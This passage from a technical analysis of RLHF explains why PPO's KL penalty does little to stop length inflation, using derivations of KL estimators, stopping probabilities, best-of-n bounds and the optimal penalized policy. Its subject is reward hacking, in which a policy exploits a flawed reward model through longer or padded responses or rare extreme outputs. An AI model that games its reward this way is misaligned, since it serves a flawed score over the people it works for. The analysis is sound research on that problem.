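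The difference matters for length because each token affects which tokens come later. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, split the gradient of the sequence KL, the direction in which the weights would have to move to change it, into two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}_t\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\sum_{s>t}\ell_s\right]$$

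Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence at position $t$ and $\ell_s$ is the log-ratio of the token at a later position $s$. Reducing the left-hand part moves the probabilities at each position closer to the reference model's. Reducing the right-hand part makes a token less likely if large log-ratios tend to follow it. A per-token penalty in the loss supplies only the left-hand part.

Suppose a response has reached a point where the trained model and the reference model would each stop with probability 0.5. If the trained model continues, it writes 50 more tokens with an average divergence of 0.05 nats, for a total of 2.5 nats, or 0.1 points at β = 0.04. With the penalty in the reward, continuing is worth 0.1 points less than stopping, so PPO tends to raise the stopping probability unless the extra text adds more than 0.1 to the score. With the penalty in the loss, the penalty does not raise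 the stopping probability, because the two models already agree at that point. It only pulls the wording of the 50 tokens towards the reference model.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* deliberately omits the right-hand part because estimates of it are noisy. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, make the same simplification when they train small models to imitate larger ones, and note that the resulting update is generally not the full gradient of the sequence KL. *Distill Where the Student Goes* lists PPO-style KL penalties among the methods that share this approximation. That classification doesn't fit the standard PPO formula, in which the penalty is part of the reward and later penalties count against earlier tokens. How strongly they count in practice also depends on GAE, but the objective itself penalizes continuing. The omission may therefore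 help explain length growth under methods with a penalty in the loss, but it can't explain length inflation in standard PPO.

### How the code estimates the divergence

Training code usually estimates the divergence from the one token that the model sampled. Three formulas are common, known as K1, K2 and K3. If $\ell$ is the sampled token's log-ratio, they are

$$\text{K1}=\ell,\qquad \text{K2}=\tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2,\qquad \text{K3}=\ell+e^{-\ell}-1$$

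K1 is the log-ratio from the standard PPO reward. The table below applies all three estimators to the earlier example, in which training shifts the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to 0.8 and 0.2. The true divergence is 0.19 nats.

| Estimator | Value if the likelier token is sampled | Value if the other token is sampled | Average | Effect of putting it in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
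| K1 | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 | No pull towards the reference model on average |
| K2 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.17 | The intended pull at each position |
| K3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.19 | A pull based on the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one |

K1 and K3 estimate the KL correctly on average, but differentiating them does not necessarily give the correct gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the effects in the last column, in agreement with Tang and Munos. For K1, the gradient averages to zero. The reference model is frozen, so differentiating the log-ratio leaves only the gradient of the trained model's log-probability, which averages to zero over the model's own samples because the probabilities always add up to one. A developer could set β to any value and see a plausible KL figure in the logs, while the penalty added only noise to the updates. According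 to *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), which cites Tang and Munos, many open-source implementations mistakenly differentiated a KL estimate directly.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, varying the KL estimator and whether it was placed in the reward or the loss, with β between 0.05 and 1. K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and the stable Qwen runs performed about as well as training with no penalty. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partially or completely at every β. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward performed better. It is also the only one of the four combinations whose expected gradient matches that of the sequence KL.

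Tang and Munos found that the choice matters less when the model stays close to the reference model. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, using K3 in the loss gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence as using a correctly differentiated penalty. In a separate experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a much larger divergence. Accounting for each token's effect on later tokens reduced the sequence KL faster than the best token-by-token method. Neither paper compares response lengths, so only the derivation supports the claim that a penalty in the loss fails to discourage the model from continuing a response.

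Even the correct estimator gives a noisy signal about length. At the 66-to-34 position used earlier, the average divergence is about 0.05 nats, but the sampled log-ratio is either +0.28 or −0.39. The small average penalty for an extra token therefore shows only over many samples. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes an estimator that reduces this noise by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position. This would make the penalty more consistent but would not raise its average per token.

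Implementation errors are unlikely to explain the length growth that Singhal and colleagues observed. They trained with TRL, one of the libraries that Tang and Munos list as possibly affected, but they describe the penalty as part of the reward. In their length-only runs on WebGPT, responses also grew far less with the penalty than without it, which would be unlikely if the penalty's expected gradient were zero.

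## What it costs to make stopping less likely

If the text added to a response matches what the reference model would have written, the KL penalty comes only from stopping later. In the simplest model of stopping, doubling the average length of a response adds about 0.31 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.012 reward points at a KL coefficient of 0.04. Standard PPO raised average scores by between 0.69 and 1.10 points on the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, so a penalty of this size would have little effect.

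The simplest model, however, greatly underestimates the KL penalty for continuing at places where the reference model is nearly certain to stop. The policy can often avoid this penalty by choosing different words earlier in the response.

### Splitting the penalty into length and text

A response determines its own length $T$. For any prompt, the chain rule for KL divergence therefore splits the sequence KL into two parts:

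$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(T)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(T)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid T)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid T)\big)\Big]$$

The first part compares how often the two models produce responses of each length. The second compares what they write at a given length, averaged over the lengths that the trained model produces. Neither part can be negative. The data-processing inequality implies only that the first part can't exceed the total, while the chain rule also shows that the second part is the remainder.

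Suppose the reference model can give only four responses to a prompt, two short and two long. The table shows two ways of training it to give long responses half the time instead of a fifth. All the numbers are invented.

| Response | Reference model | Trained model A | Trained model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, first wording | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Short, second wording | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
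| Long, first wording | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Long, second wording | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| KL from length (nats) | | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| KL from text (nats) | | 0 | 0.18 |

Both models have the same distribution of lengths. Model A still gives the two long wordings equal probability, as the reference model does, so its KL divergence comes only from the change in length. Model B also gives one long wording more probability than the other, which nearly doubles its KL divergence.

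The KL penalty for reaching a given distribution of lengths is smallest when the policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends only on the response's length. Responses of the same length then keep their relative probabilities. PPO may incur a penalty well above this minimum, because training usually changes the wording too.

In a real model the factor affects many tokens, but in the simplest case it affects only the EOS token. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a mathematical treatment of language models as probability distributions over strings, derives the stopping probability as the chance that a response is already complete, given that it begins with the words so far. If that chance never depends on which words came before, a model can produce any distribution of lengths by changing only its stopping probabilities.

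### A constant stopping probability

Consider again a model with a constant stopping probability. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.005 doubles the average length from 100 tokens to 200. Suppose training leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged.

An average response from the trained model now has 199 tokens at which the model continued and one at which it stopped. The probability of continuing rose from 0.99 to 0.995, so each continuation token has a log-ratio of ln(0.995/0.99), or 0.00504. The probability of stopping halved, so the EOS token has a log-ratio of −0.69. The sequence KL is

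$$199 \times 0.00504 - 0.69 \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}$$

At β = 0.04, the KL term subtracts 0.040 points across the continuation tokens and adds 0.028 at the EOS token, for a net penalty of 0.012 points. The net effect varies with response length. Responses of up to 138 tokens, about half of the trained model's responses, receive a net bonus because the bonus at the EOS token is larger than the penalties before it. A 400-token response has a total log-ratio of 1.32 and loses 0.053 points.

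For any constant stopping probability $p$ under the reference model and $q$ under the trained model, the same calculation gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{q}\left[\,q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the divergence at one position, and $1/q$ is the average number of positions. When both probabilities are small, this comes very close to a simpler formula that depends only on $k$, the factor by which the average length grows:

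$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{seq}} \approx k - 1 - \ln k$$

| Growth in average length | KL (nats) | Cost at β = 0.04 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent longer | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 50 percent longer | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| Twice as long | 0.31 | 0.012 |
| Three times as long | 0.90 | 0.036 |
| Five times as long | 2.39 | 0.096 |
| Ten times as long | 6.70 | 0.268 |

Small increases in length add almost nothing to the KL penalty, because at that scale the penalty grows with the square of the increase. Making responses 10 percent longer incurs about a sixty-fifth of the penalty for doubling them. A reward that grows in direct proportion to the increase therefore outweighs the penalty at first, however large the coefficient.

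In this model, the way to double the average length with the least KL divergence is to lower the stopping probability by the same amount at every position. This is because the least divergent way to raise the average is to multiply the probability of each length by a factor that grows exponentially with length. If the stopping probability was constant before this change, it is still constant afterward, but lower.

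Doubling a 100-token response by making stopping less likely adds 0.0031 nats of KL divergence per extra token, a sixteenth of the 0.05 nats assumed earlier for the text itself. If the wording did diverge by 0.05 nats per token, the 100 extra tokens would add 5 nats, compared with 0.31 nats from the change in stopping.

A lower EOS probability can lengthen output even without a reward for length. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes an earlier finding that models that write about images, after supervised training on long captions, often continue after they have covered everything relevant, partly because the training reduced the EOS probability. Those models had no KL penalty, so the finding doesn't show how large a penalty this reduction would incur.

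### Where continuing is expensive

Real models stop almost only at the end of a sentence or at another natural stopping point, so making responses longer requires larger changes to the stopping probability at fewer places. The exact formula still applies if $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of stopping at each of these points.

Suppose the reference model stops at half of all sentence ends, and training lowers that to a quarter. The average response grows from two sentences to four. The divergence is 0.13 nats at each sentence end, and the trained model reaches four of them on average, so the total is 0.52 nats. The same doubling produced a divergence of 0.31 nats when the model could stop at any token.

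| Possible endings | Change in stopping probability | Change in average length | KL (nats) | Cost at β = 0.04 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.01 to 0.005 | 100 to 200 tokens | 0.31 | 0.012 |
| Sentence ends, stop and continue equally likely | 0.5 to 0.25 | 2 to 4 sentences | 0.52 | 0.021 |
| Sentence ends, stop likely | 0.9 to 0.45 | 1.1 to 2.2 sentences | 1.39 | 0.056 |
| Sentence ends, stop nearly certain | 0.99 to 0.5 | 1.01 to 2 sentences | 3.23 | 0.129 |

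In the last row, the reference model continues 1% of the time and the trained model 50% of the time. This fiftyfold increase gives each decision to continue a log-ratio of 3.9, and each sentence end contributes 1.61 nats on average. The total is twice that because the reference model is just as likely to stop at the next sentence end, where the trained model again raises the probability of continuing.

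When the reference model almost always writes one sentence, the KL penalty soon makes longer extensions impractical. To average five sentences, the trained model would have to lower its stopping probability from 0.99 to 0.2. That would add 15.9 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.64 points at β = 0.04, which is nearly all of the 0.70 points that standard PPO gained on WebGPT. The penalty for continuing approaches infinity as the reference model's stopping probability approaches 1.

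A KL penalty would limit length well in tasks where the right place to stop is obvious, such as answering a factual question in one word. But in open-ended writing, there are many acceptable places to stop, and the reference model rarely assigns a high probability to stopping at any one of them.

### Choosing words that lead to longer responses

A point where the reference model would almost certainly stop matters only if the response reaches it. Language models condition each token on everything before it, so earlier words can make a long continuation likely even under the reference model. After "There are three main reasons", for example, the reference model will almost always continue past the first reason, so the policy doesn't have to override a stop there.

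The cost of this route depends on how unusual the opening is. Suppose the reference model begins 20 percent of its answers with a list, that answers with a list average 150 tokens, and that other answers average 50. Its overall average is then 70 tokens. If training raises the share of lists to 60 percent and changes nothing else, the average rises to 110 tokens. The sequence KL is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.38 \text{ nats}$$

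or 0.015 points at β = 0.04. Responses have become 57 percent longer, although the stopping probability after any given text is the same as before. All the divergence occurs at the choice of opening.

The general rule for the cheapest lengthening contains this route as a special case. Let $h(T)$ be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of a response of length $T$. For any partial response, let $W$ be the average value of $h(T)$ over all the ways in which the reference model might complete it. Then each next token $w$ has the probability

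$$\pi_\theta(w\mid x,y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid x,y_{<t}) \times \frac{W(y_{<t},w)}{W(y_{<t})}$$

A token becomes more likely if the reference model tends to produce longer responses after it than after the alternatives. The EOS token usually becomes less likely because it ends the response immediately, while words that introduce a list or a second argument become more likely. When the choice of words doesn't affect length, only the EOS probability changes, as in the constant case.

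The sample WebGPT answers that Singhal and colleagues print contain many connectives such as "Additionally". Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model wrote one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO model began with nearly the same sentence and added six more, with openings such as "Additionally", "It should also be noted" and "Overall". It wrote three more sentences after the one that began with "Finally". Once a response contains "Additionally", the reference model is almost certain to write at least another clause, so changing one token can add a whole sentence. These are selected examples, and they don't show how often such words became more common or what their log-ratios were.

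### The longest of eight responses

The calculations so far use invented stopping probabilities. The spread of lengths that a real SFT model produces would give a better estimate. Singhal and colleagues provide some evidence of that spread with a baseline that keeps the longest of eight SFT responses to each prompt.

| Dataset | SFT average (tokens) | Longest of eight | Standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
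| WebGPT | 100 | 141 | 230 |
| Stack | 203 | 249 | 257 |
| RLCD | 59 | 117 | 94 |

There is a known limit on the KL divergence of this kind of selection. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, study the general procedure of drawing $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. They prove that its KL divergence from the original model is at most

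$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This formula is not exact, although earlier papers had treated it as if it were. In the paper's example, a model has only two possible responses, each with probability one half. Selecting from more samples can never raise the KL divergence above ln 2, or 0.69 nats, yet the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. The formula is close to exact when no single response is likely. With eight samples and no response more likely than one in ten thousand, the error is at most about 0.01 nats.

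For eight samples the limit is ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.20 nats. Length can serve as the score. The theorem assumes that no two responses tie, but choosing at random between equally long responses keeps the divergence within the same limit. Random tie-breaking also keeps the distribution of text at each length the same as the reference model's, so all the divergence comes from the length part of the decomposition.

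On RLCD, then, a model could average 117 tokens, almost twice the SFT average, with a KL divergence of at most 1.20 nats, a penalty of 0.048 points at β = 0.04. Standard PPO averaged only 94 tokens. A model could match that with at most 0.73 nats by giving the longest of eight responses on 60 percent of prompts and an ordinary response on the others. The penalty would be at most 0.029 points at β = 0.04 and 0.087 at β = 0.12, whereas standard PPO raised the average score by 1.10 points. Both penalties are small, which helps explain why tripling the coefficient had no visible effect on length there.

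Singhal and colleagues sampled with settings that exclude the least likely tokens at each position and discourage repetition. The limit of 1.20 nats is relative to the SFT model under those settings, but PPO's penalty normally uses the models' unmodified probabilities.

WebGPT is different. Choosing the longest of eight added 41 tokens, while standard PPO added 130, so its average of 230 tokens lies well beyond the reach of this selection. The limit for best-of-eight sampling therefore doesn't tell us what that increase cost. (On Stack, both methods ran into the 256-token limit, and the comparison shows little.)

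The constant-probability model also overstates how much responses to a given prompt vary in length. If the SFT model had stopped with the same probability at every token, the longest of eight responses would have averaged roughly 215 tokens on WebGPT and 155 on RLCD, even with the 256-token limit. The actual averages were 141 and 117. This narrower spread makes long responses rarer, so reaching them takes a larger KL divergence.

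Research on smaller neural networks suggests one reason a model's stopping probability is far from constant. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) compared networks trained to predict the EOS token with otherwise identical networks that weren't. On three tasks, the networks trained to predict EOS tracked the length generated so far in their internal states. A model that does this can become more likely to stop as a response approaches the usual length. This explanation is plausible but untested here, because the experiments predate current language models and measured how well the networks handled unfamiliar lengths.

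If we assume instead that lengths for a given prompt follow a normal distribution, we can estimate its width. The largest of eight draws from a normal distribution lies 1.42 standard deviations above the mean on average. An increase of 41 tokens therefore implies a standard deviation of about 29 tokens on WebGPT. The cheapest way to move the mean of a normal distribution by $\Delta$ without changing anything else costs

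$$\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Moving the WebGPT average from 100 to 230 tokens is a shift of 4.5 standard deviations and would cost about 10 nats, or 0.41 points at β = 0.04. The constant-probability model puts the cost of the same increase at 0.47 nats, or 0.019 points.

These estimates differ twentyfold because the result depends heavily on the far end of the length distribution, which an average of eight samples barely reflects. The higher figure is probably too high, because response lengths tend to have a longer right tail than a normal distribution, and because training cut WebGPT responses off at 156 tokens, so no penalty applied beyond that point. But even 0.41 points is less than the 0.70-point rise in the score.

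The earlier calculation for the length-only run on WebGPT left out the KL divergence added by stopping later, which the normal estimate lets us include. At 118 tokens, where responses stopped growing, it is only about 0.02 nats per additional token. With the 0.05 nats assumed for the text, the total is 0.07, less than half of the 0.16 needed to balance the reward, so the KL divergence from stopping later doesn't explain why growth ended there.

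### A theorem about stopping decisions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, offer a theorem that seems to express the same idea in general form. They study models that solve a problem, check the answer and either stop or try again. They divide each response into attempts, which consist of many tokens, and decisions between stopping and retrying. If attempt $k$ has $L_k$ tokens and the response contains $K$ attempts, the summed log-ratios split into

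$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\ell_{k,j} \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{\,\text{decision}}_{k}$$

where each $\ell$ is a log-ratio. The first sum has one term for every token of every attempt, and the second has one term per decision. Their Theorem 3.2 states that the immediate penalty for an attempt grows in proportion to its length, while the immediate penalty for a decision stays roughly constant. For attempts of 100 to 500 tokens, they put the difference at about two orders of magnitude. The reward, by contrast, applies equally to both kinds of choice. They conclude that the KL penalty holds back changes to the content and leaves decisions about stopping relatively free.

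The theorem covers only the immediate penalty on a decision to continue. In standard PPO, later penalties also count against that decision. In the proof's retry example, the expected penalty on the next attempt is far larger than the penalty on the decision to retry. The theorem alone therefore doesn't establish that PPO training can make a model continue while the penalty keeps its wording in place, which would explain length inflation.

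Suppose the model raises the probability of continuing from 0.5 to 0.75, a log-ratio of 0.41, and then writes 200 tokens. If the wording of those tokens diverges from the reference model's by 0.05 nats per token, they add 10 nats, for a total of 10.4. If the wording matches, the total is 0.41. Continuing incurs a small KL penalty only if the wording matches, and the theorem doesn't establish that it does.

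The claim about content needs a similar qualification, because the proof bounds the penalty on an attempt by assuming that every token has a typical log-ratio. Under that assumption, the penalty can be larger for a longer attempt. But a long attempt whose wording follows the reference model has no penalty, and positive and negative log-ratios can partly cancel within any response.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an invented arithmetic problem. The model answers wrongly, retries and then answers correctly, and each answer is eight tokens long. They calculate that the penalty's pull is 0.186 on the parameter that controls answers, 0.079 on the one that controls retrying after a wrong answer, and 0.002 on the one that controls stopping after a right answer.

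The calculation wrongly multiplies the log-ratio of a whole answer by eight to account for its eight tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is already the sum over all eight. Without the multiplication, the pull on the answer parameter falls to 0.003 and the pull on the retry parameter falls to 0.021. After this correction, the penalty in this example restrains the decision to continue more than it restrains the content.

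The training experiments are inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model to multiply numbers using GRPO and another using supervised examples of retrying. On problems with three-digit and six-digit numbers, the GRPO model answered 90 percent correctly and the supervised model 49 percent. With three-digit and nine-digit numbers, accuracy fell to 34 percent and zero. The GRPO model still rejected 40 to 60 percent of its wrong answers on unfamiliar problems, while the supervised model rejected almost none on the harder ones.

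These results suggest that reinforcement learning improved decisions about when to retry. They don't show that a weak penalty on decisions was the reason, because every GRPO run used the same coefficient, 0.001, and none omitted the penalty. The paper also doesn't report how much of the KL divergence came from decisions and how much from content. The theorem concerns a penalty in the reward, but the training settings list a KL coefficient for the loss. A penalty in the loss ignores later text, so the theorem's focus on immediate penalties fits it better than it fits standard PPO.

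The derivation also leaves out PPO's clipping rule. Zhao and colleagues argue that the imbalance would persist with clipping because it comes from the sum over tokens, but they acknowledge that matching the theory to a particular algorithm would take more work.

### Changing a few tokens or many

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) contains a related lemma about training without correct answers. It concerns a form of GRPO in which a model answers each question several times and earns a reward for each answer that agrees with the majority. The reward depends only on the final answer, which may be a few tokens at the end of a long chain of reasoning. By the lemma, a token-by-token KL penalty favours concentrating the change in the model on those few tokens.

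The argument uses the K3 estimator, which is zero when the two models assign the sampled token the same probability and positive otherwise. Changing the reasoning adds a penalty at every altered position, while changing the answer adds one only at the answer's positions. If 500 reasoning tokens each diverge by 0.05 nats, the penalty totals 25 nats. A four-token answer adds only 4 nats even if each token diverges by a full nat.

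An EOS token or the opening of a list is a small part of a response, but it can have a large effect on the response's length, and therefore on a reward that favours length.

The lemma's proof is informal, though, and it counts changed positions without measuring how much each one diverges. The stopping calculations show why that count can mislead. Lowering the stopping probability slightly at every token doubled the average length with a KL divergence of 0.31 nats. Overriding a single near-certain stop produced 1.61 nats, about five times as much, even though it changed only one position. Changing a few tokens keeps the divergence small only if the reference model already assigned the alternatives reasonably high probability. The lemma's sounder claim is that a model reduces its penalty by leaving unchanged any token that has no effect on the reward.

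In the accompanying experiments, models trained on majority votes improved at first and then deteriorated. Their final answers became less varied until they gave the same answer to whole batches of different questions. When Ye, Zhang and colleagues blocked the reward from directly updating the answer tokens, training stayed stable, so the collapse evidently depended on those updates. But the experiments can't show that the KL penalty concentrated the change in the answer tokens. The main training runs used a single KL coefficient, 0.005, and a reward that depends only on the answer could have had the same effect without a penalty.

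## How large the coefficient would have to be

The exact solution to the penalized objective shows how large β would have to be to hold length down. If the score rises by 0.0054 points per token, the estimate from WebGPT, and the reference model has a constant stopping probability of 0.01, β would have to exceed about 0.54 just to keep the average length finite. Singhal and colleagues found that values above 0.12 impeded learning. However, the solution describes a fully optimized model, and their runs added much less length than it predicts.

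### The model that maximizes the objective

Take the reference model's probability for each possible response, multiply it by the exponential of the response's score divided by β, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the unscaled values over all responses. To check that no other model does better, solve this equation for $R$ and substitute the result into the objective for a single prompt:

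$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every model $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof with β written out. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

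For example, suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 points higher. At the optimum, the higher-scoring one is 12 times as likely as the other if β is 0.04, and 2.3 times as likely if β is 0.12.

### A score that rises with every token

The first calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum exactly and that there is no cap on response length. It also assumes that the score depends only on length, rising by $s$ = 0.0054 points for every extra token without limit, and that the reference model stops with probability $p$ = 0.01 at every position, so its responses average 100 tokens.

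Under these assumptions the optimal model also has a constant stopping probability:

$$q = 1-(1-p)\,e^{s/\beta} \approx p - \frac{s}{\beta}$$

The stopping probability falls to zero when $s/\beta$ reaches about 0.01, which happens at β ≈ 0.54. At or below that value of β, the objective has no optimum with a finite average length, because lengthening the response always increases the net reward.

The threshold follows from the KL divergence of stopping later, derived earlier. Raising the average length by one token adds very little KL divergence at first and 0.005 nats once the average has doubled. The added divergence approaches 0.01 nats as responses grow but never exceeds it. If β times 0.01 is less than the score for one more token, the added penalty is smaller than the added score at every length.

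The threshold is roughly the slope times the reference model's average length. On RLCD, the slope from the length analysis was about 0.02 points per token and the SFT average was 59 tokens, so the threshold is about 1.2.

In practice, the generation cap keeps responses finite. With a stopping probability of 0.01, 21 percent of responses would reach WebGPT's training cap of 156 tokens. If a response that reaches the cap receives the score for its length, 78 percent of responses reach the cap at the optimum for β = 0.12.

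### A bell-shaped distribution of lengths

Real response lengths vary less than a constant stopping probability implies. Suppose instead that the reference model's lengths for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Keep the same slope, and again assume full optimization and no cap. Multiplying a normal distribution by $e^{sT/\beta}$ moves its mean without changing its width, and the shift is

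$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 s}{\beta}$$

The standard deviation strongly affects the result because the formula squares it. The table uses an assumed value of 50 tokens and an estimate of 29 tokens from the longest-of-eight comparison. That estimate may be too low for training because the evaluation's sampling settings probably narrowed the range of lengths.

| β | Average length, constant stopping probability | Tokens added, σ = 50 | Tokens added, σ = 29 |
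|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No finite optimum | 340 | 114 |
| 0.12 | No finite optimum | 110 | 38 |
| 1.08 | 199 | 13 | 4 |
| 1.35 | 166 | 10 | 3 |
| 5.4 | 111 | 3 | 1 |

With a spread of 50 tokens, limiting growth to 10 tokens takes a coefficient of 1.35, more than eleven times the largest value that Singhal and colleagues could use. With a spread of 29 tokens, it takes about 0.45, still nearly four times their largest usable value.

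### Why the runs fell short of the optimum

On WebGPT, the model trained at β = 0.12 added only 20 tokens. The bell-shaped calculation predicts an increase of 110 or 38 tokens, depending on the spread, and the constant-stopping calculation predicts that most responses will reach the cap. The comparison is less useful at β = 0.04, because the observed increase of 130 tokens lies between the two bell-shaped predictions and the 256-token limit in the evaluation probably reduced that increase.

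The increase at 0.12 may be smaller because the reward levels off. The slope of 0.0054 is an average over the rise from 100 to 230 tokens, and if the score stopped rising at 130 tokens, PPO would gain little reward from longer responses. But the first extra tokens seem to have raised the score by more than the average. At β = 0.12, each of the 20 added tokens accounts for about 0.0085 points in the length analysis, and a steeper slope makes the predicted growth larger.

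The length-only run on WebGPT provides a check because its reward rises by the same amount with each token up to 156. With β at 0.04, the optimal policy would average about 150 tokens or slightly more under either bell-shaped distribution. The trained model averaged 118 tokens, a length at which the reward was still rising.

Training may also have ended too early, since a policy that starts at the reference model needs time to reach the optimum. Singhal and colleagues generally saw no improvement from longer runs, but that doesn't rule out slow progress at the higher coefficient.

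A third possibility is that the added text diverged from the reference model's. The optimal model changes its wording only where the change earns enough reward to cover the penalty. PPO adjusts one network from noisy samples, so it also makes changes that earn nothing. If such changes add $d$ nats per token, each extra token brings a net gain of only $s-\beta d$, and the predicted shift becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\left(\frac{s}{\beta}-d\right)$$

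To match the observed 20 tokens at β = 0.12, $d$ would have to be about 0.037 nats with a spread of 50 tokens, or 0.021 with a spread of 29. These values are plausible, but they come from fitting the formula to one result. For the length-only run, $d$ would have to be about 0.14 or 0.15 nats per token. A lower β allows more drift in wording, which could explain some of the difference, but short training probably contributed too.

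Drift in wording also lowers the threshold coefficient. With a constant stopping probability of 0.01 and 0.037 nats of unrewarded divergence per token, the average length becomes finite once β exceeds about 0.11. The threshold is 0.54 for a model that diverges from the reference model only in when it stops. In real training, PPO's imprecision is part of what limits length.

### Why β means little without the scale of the reward

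The optimum depends only on the ratio of the score to the coefficient, $R/\beta$. Multiplying every score by a constant $c$ therefore has the same effect as dividing β by $c$, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. If the WebGPT reward model's scores were twice as large, the slope would be 0.0108 and the threshold would rise from 0.54 to about 1.07. PPO at the same β would then push the policy more strongly toward longer responses. The ranking of responses would stay the same, so a test of how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher would not detect the change.

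Adding a constant to every score, by contrast, changes nothing at the optimum, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

This affects reward scaling, a common adjustment that subtracts a running average from the scores and divides them by their running standard deviation. Dividing by a standard deviation of 3 would give the same optimum as tripling β. When Singhal and colleagues tried reward scaling on WebGPT at the standard coefficient, average length fell from 230 tokens to 128 and the score from 0.25 to −0.05, close to the 120 tokens and −0.06 they got by tripling β. On RLCD, reward scaling reduced average length to 82 tokens, compared with 97 when they tripled β. A larger standard deviation on RLCD could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't give the values.

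### One price for every kind of change

At the optimum, the relative probability of two responses changes by a factor of $e^{(R_A-R_B)/\beta}$, regardless of why their scores differ. A half-point gain from a correct explanation therefore raises a response's relative probability by the same factor as a half-point gain from 93 extra tokens.

Suppose the reference model includes the correct explanation in 20 percent of its answers. At β = 0.12, the optimal model includes it in 94 percent. At β = 1.35, which limits length growth to 10 tokens when the spread is 50, it includes the explanation in only 27 percent. At β = 5.4, which still allows 11 percent length growth under a constant stopping probability, it includes the explanation in 22 percent.

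The penalty favours changes that gain more reward per nat. In this invented example, doubling the average length in the constant-stopping case adds 0.54 points of reward for 0.31 nats, or about 1.8 points per nat. Raising the share of answers with the correct explanation from 20 to 94 percent adds 0.37 points for 1.3 nats, or about 0.3 per nat. Doubling the length therefore gains six times as much reward per nat.

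When β is large, the shift in the average of any measurable feature $f$ of a response is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f,R)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance measures how strongly the feature and the score vary together in the reference model's own responses. In this range, tripling β reduces the growth in length and the gain in accuracy alike to a third. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that tightening a KL limit only narrows the range of models over which training maximizes the same flawed reward. The paper favours correcting the reward.

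### Heavy-tailed reward errors

With some reward errors, a KL penalty of any strength can fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as the sum of a response's true value and an error. They prove that if the scores of the reference model's responses have a heavy tail and a finite mean, a policy can combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

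A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose scores exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. Raising their frequency to once in a thousand adds about 2 points to the average score and 0.006 nats of KL divergence. Raising the frequency of scores above one million to once in a million also adds about 2 points, but only about 0.00001 nats. A policy can therefore gain the same reward with less and less divergence by producing ever rarer and more extreme responses.

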